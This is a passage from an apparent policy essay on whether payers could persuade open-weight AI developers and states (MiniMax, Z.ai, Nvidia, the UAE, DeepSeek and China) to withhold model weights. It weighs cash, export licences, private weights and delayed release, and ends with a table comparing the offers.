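Even a generous contract would leave out customers who want to modify the weights or who distrust Chinese companies no matter who owns the servers. If the contract led Z.ai to close its models, a smaller laboratory could become famous by publishing the best open one, as DeepSeek did with R1.

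### A seller of chips or cloud services

Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, so it can profit from a model that earns no revenue itself. Its revenue exceeded $200 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. If publishing its own models raised that by 0.1 per cent, Nvidia would make about $140 million more in gross profit a year, given its gross margin of about 70 per cent. Nobody has measured the effect, but a cash offer large enough to persuade MiniMax to withhold its weights would hardly matter to Nvidia.

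Export licences might persuade Nvidia to keep its frontier weights private. The American government decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it could approve a new product on that condition. Approval could be worth billions of dollars, but the chips would also strengthen the Chinese laboratories whose releases the payers want to prevent. A licence for a country friendlier to the United States would avoid this problem, though Nvidia can already sell to most such countries.

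The promise would have to cover models that Nvidia pays others to make. Otherwise, Nvidia could stop publishing its own models and give more money to the Allen Institute for AI, whose fully open models it already helps to fund. Nvidia also benefits when other companies release weights, so it would still have a reason to lobby against a wider agreement. Its position may change, since it has announced that Jensen Huang, its chief executive and a prominent supporter of open models, has resigned.

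Amazon also sells chips and cloud services, and its customers can run Ergo on its machines. It could withhold the weights of later versions and still sell access through its cloud, as Alibaba does with Qwen 3 Max, so it might need a smaller inducement than Nvidia.

### A state that wants independence

A state can have its own model without releasing the weights. Most national AI projects publish their weights, but Consensus Drift identifies three that are clearly closed, including Oman's Moein, which is for internal government use.

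The UAE could get this kind of independence from the arrangement suggested earlier, in which a state keeps its own weights and trains on shared machines in return for not publishing. The UAE's G is probably small unless it values the publicity highly.

An ordinary API subscription would be a poor substitute, especially after the June order against Anthropic, described in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Even with its own weights, the UAE would depend on foreign suppliers for new chips and on the operator of the shared machines for further training.

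This group could grow if the large developers accept payment. Consensus Drift suggests that if Meta and Alibaba publish less, some countries that now build on their models may train their own from scratch. Most would probably publish those models. They would start well behind the frontier, but payers might have to bargain with more governments later.

### A founder or state that wants prestige

Liang Wenfeng may be the hardest person to pay. In a 2024 interview he described open release as more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said that giving things away earned a company respect. According to Stan, his company, DeepSeek, raised $15 billion in October 2026. The high estimate of G for a laboratory the size of Z.ai is about 1 per cent of that, so a payment that small would not impress him.

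He might accept a delay more readily than permanent secrecy. DeepSeek could announce its model, let independent scientists test it, and publish the weights six months later. If every open developer accepted the same delay, DeepSeek could still have the best open model, although it would look further behind the closed ones. An international research prize or a leading role in a joint safety project could add some recognition. None of this would replace the excitement of giving millions of people a frontier model the day it was finished.

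The Chinese government has similar reasons to care about release. In July, 29 countries signed on as founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang compare the organization with the development bank that China launched a decade earlier, and they see access to models as its main benefit. One Chinese scholar hopes that countries using Chinese models will also accept Chinese technical standards, a strategy he calls "using technology to carry rules".

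Beijing could meet part of this aim by giving member countries free API access, with China or a joint international fund paying for the servers. But countries that want to run models themselves would see the change as a broken promise, and China would lose some of its advantage over the American companies it criticises.

### Comparing the offers

The judgements in the last column are rough. They assume that payers can agree among themselves and that the holdout believes their promises.

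| Holdout | Main gain from release | Best offer | What it leaves unmet | Could payers outbid it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial laboratory (MiniMax) | Revenue and a wider market | Permission to rent more machines, or cash | Outside improvements, and competition from models that others publish | Probably |
| Challenger (Z.ai) | Customers who would ignore its API | Distribution through trusted cloud companies, with guaranteed sales | Customers who want the weights, and the chance for a new challenger to take its place | Perhaps, at a high price |
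| Seller of chips or cloud services (Nvidia) | Sales of other products | Export licences | The extra sales that all open models bring | Unlikely with cash, possible with licences |
| State seeking independence (UAE) | A model that nobody can switch off | Private weights, local chips and shared training | Dependence on others for new chips and training | Probably, if the guarantee is firm |
| Founder or state seeking prestige (Liang Wenfeng, China) | Recognition and influence | A common delay, with public credit for the model | Immediate sharing, and standing among users who want weights | Unlikely for permanent restraint, possible for delay |

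A holdout can move from one row to another. For example, DeepSeek's new investors, who include Tencent and the battery maker CATL, may eventually want the company to earn more from its models. Liang could then find a closed release more attractive, and the payers might be able to wait for that instead of making an offer large enough to change his mind today.
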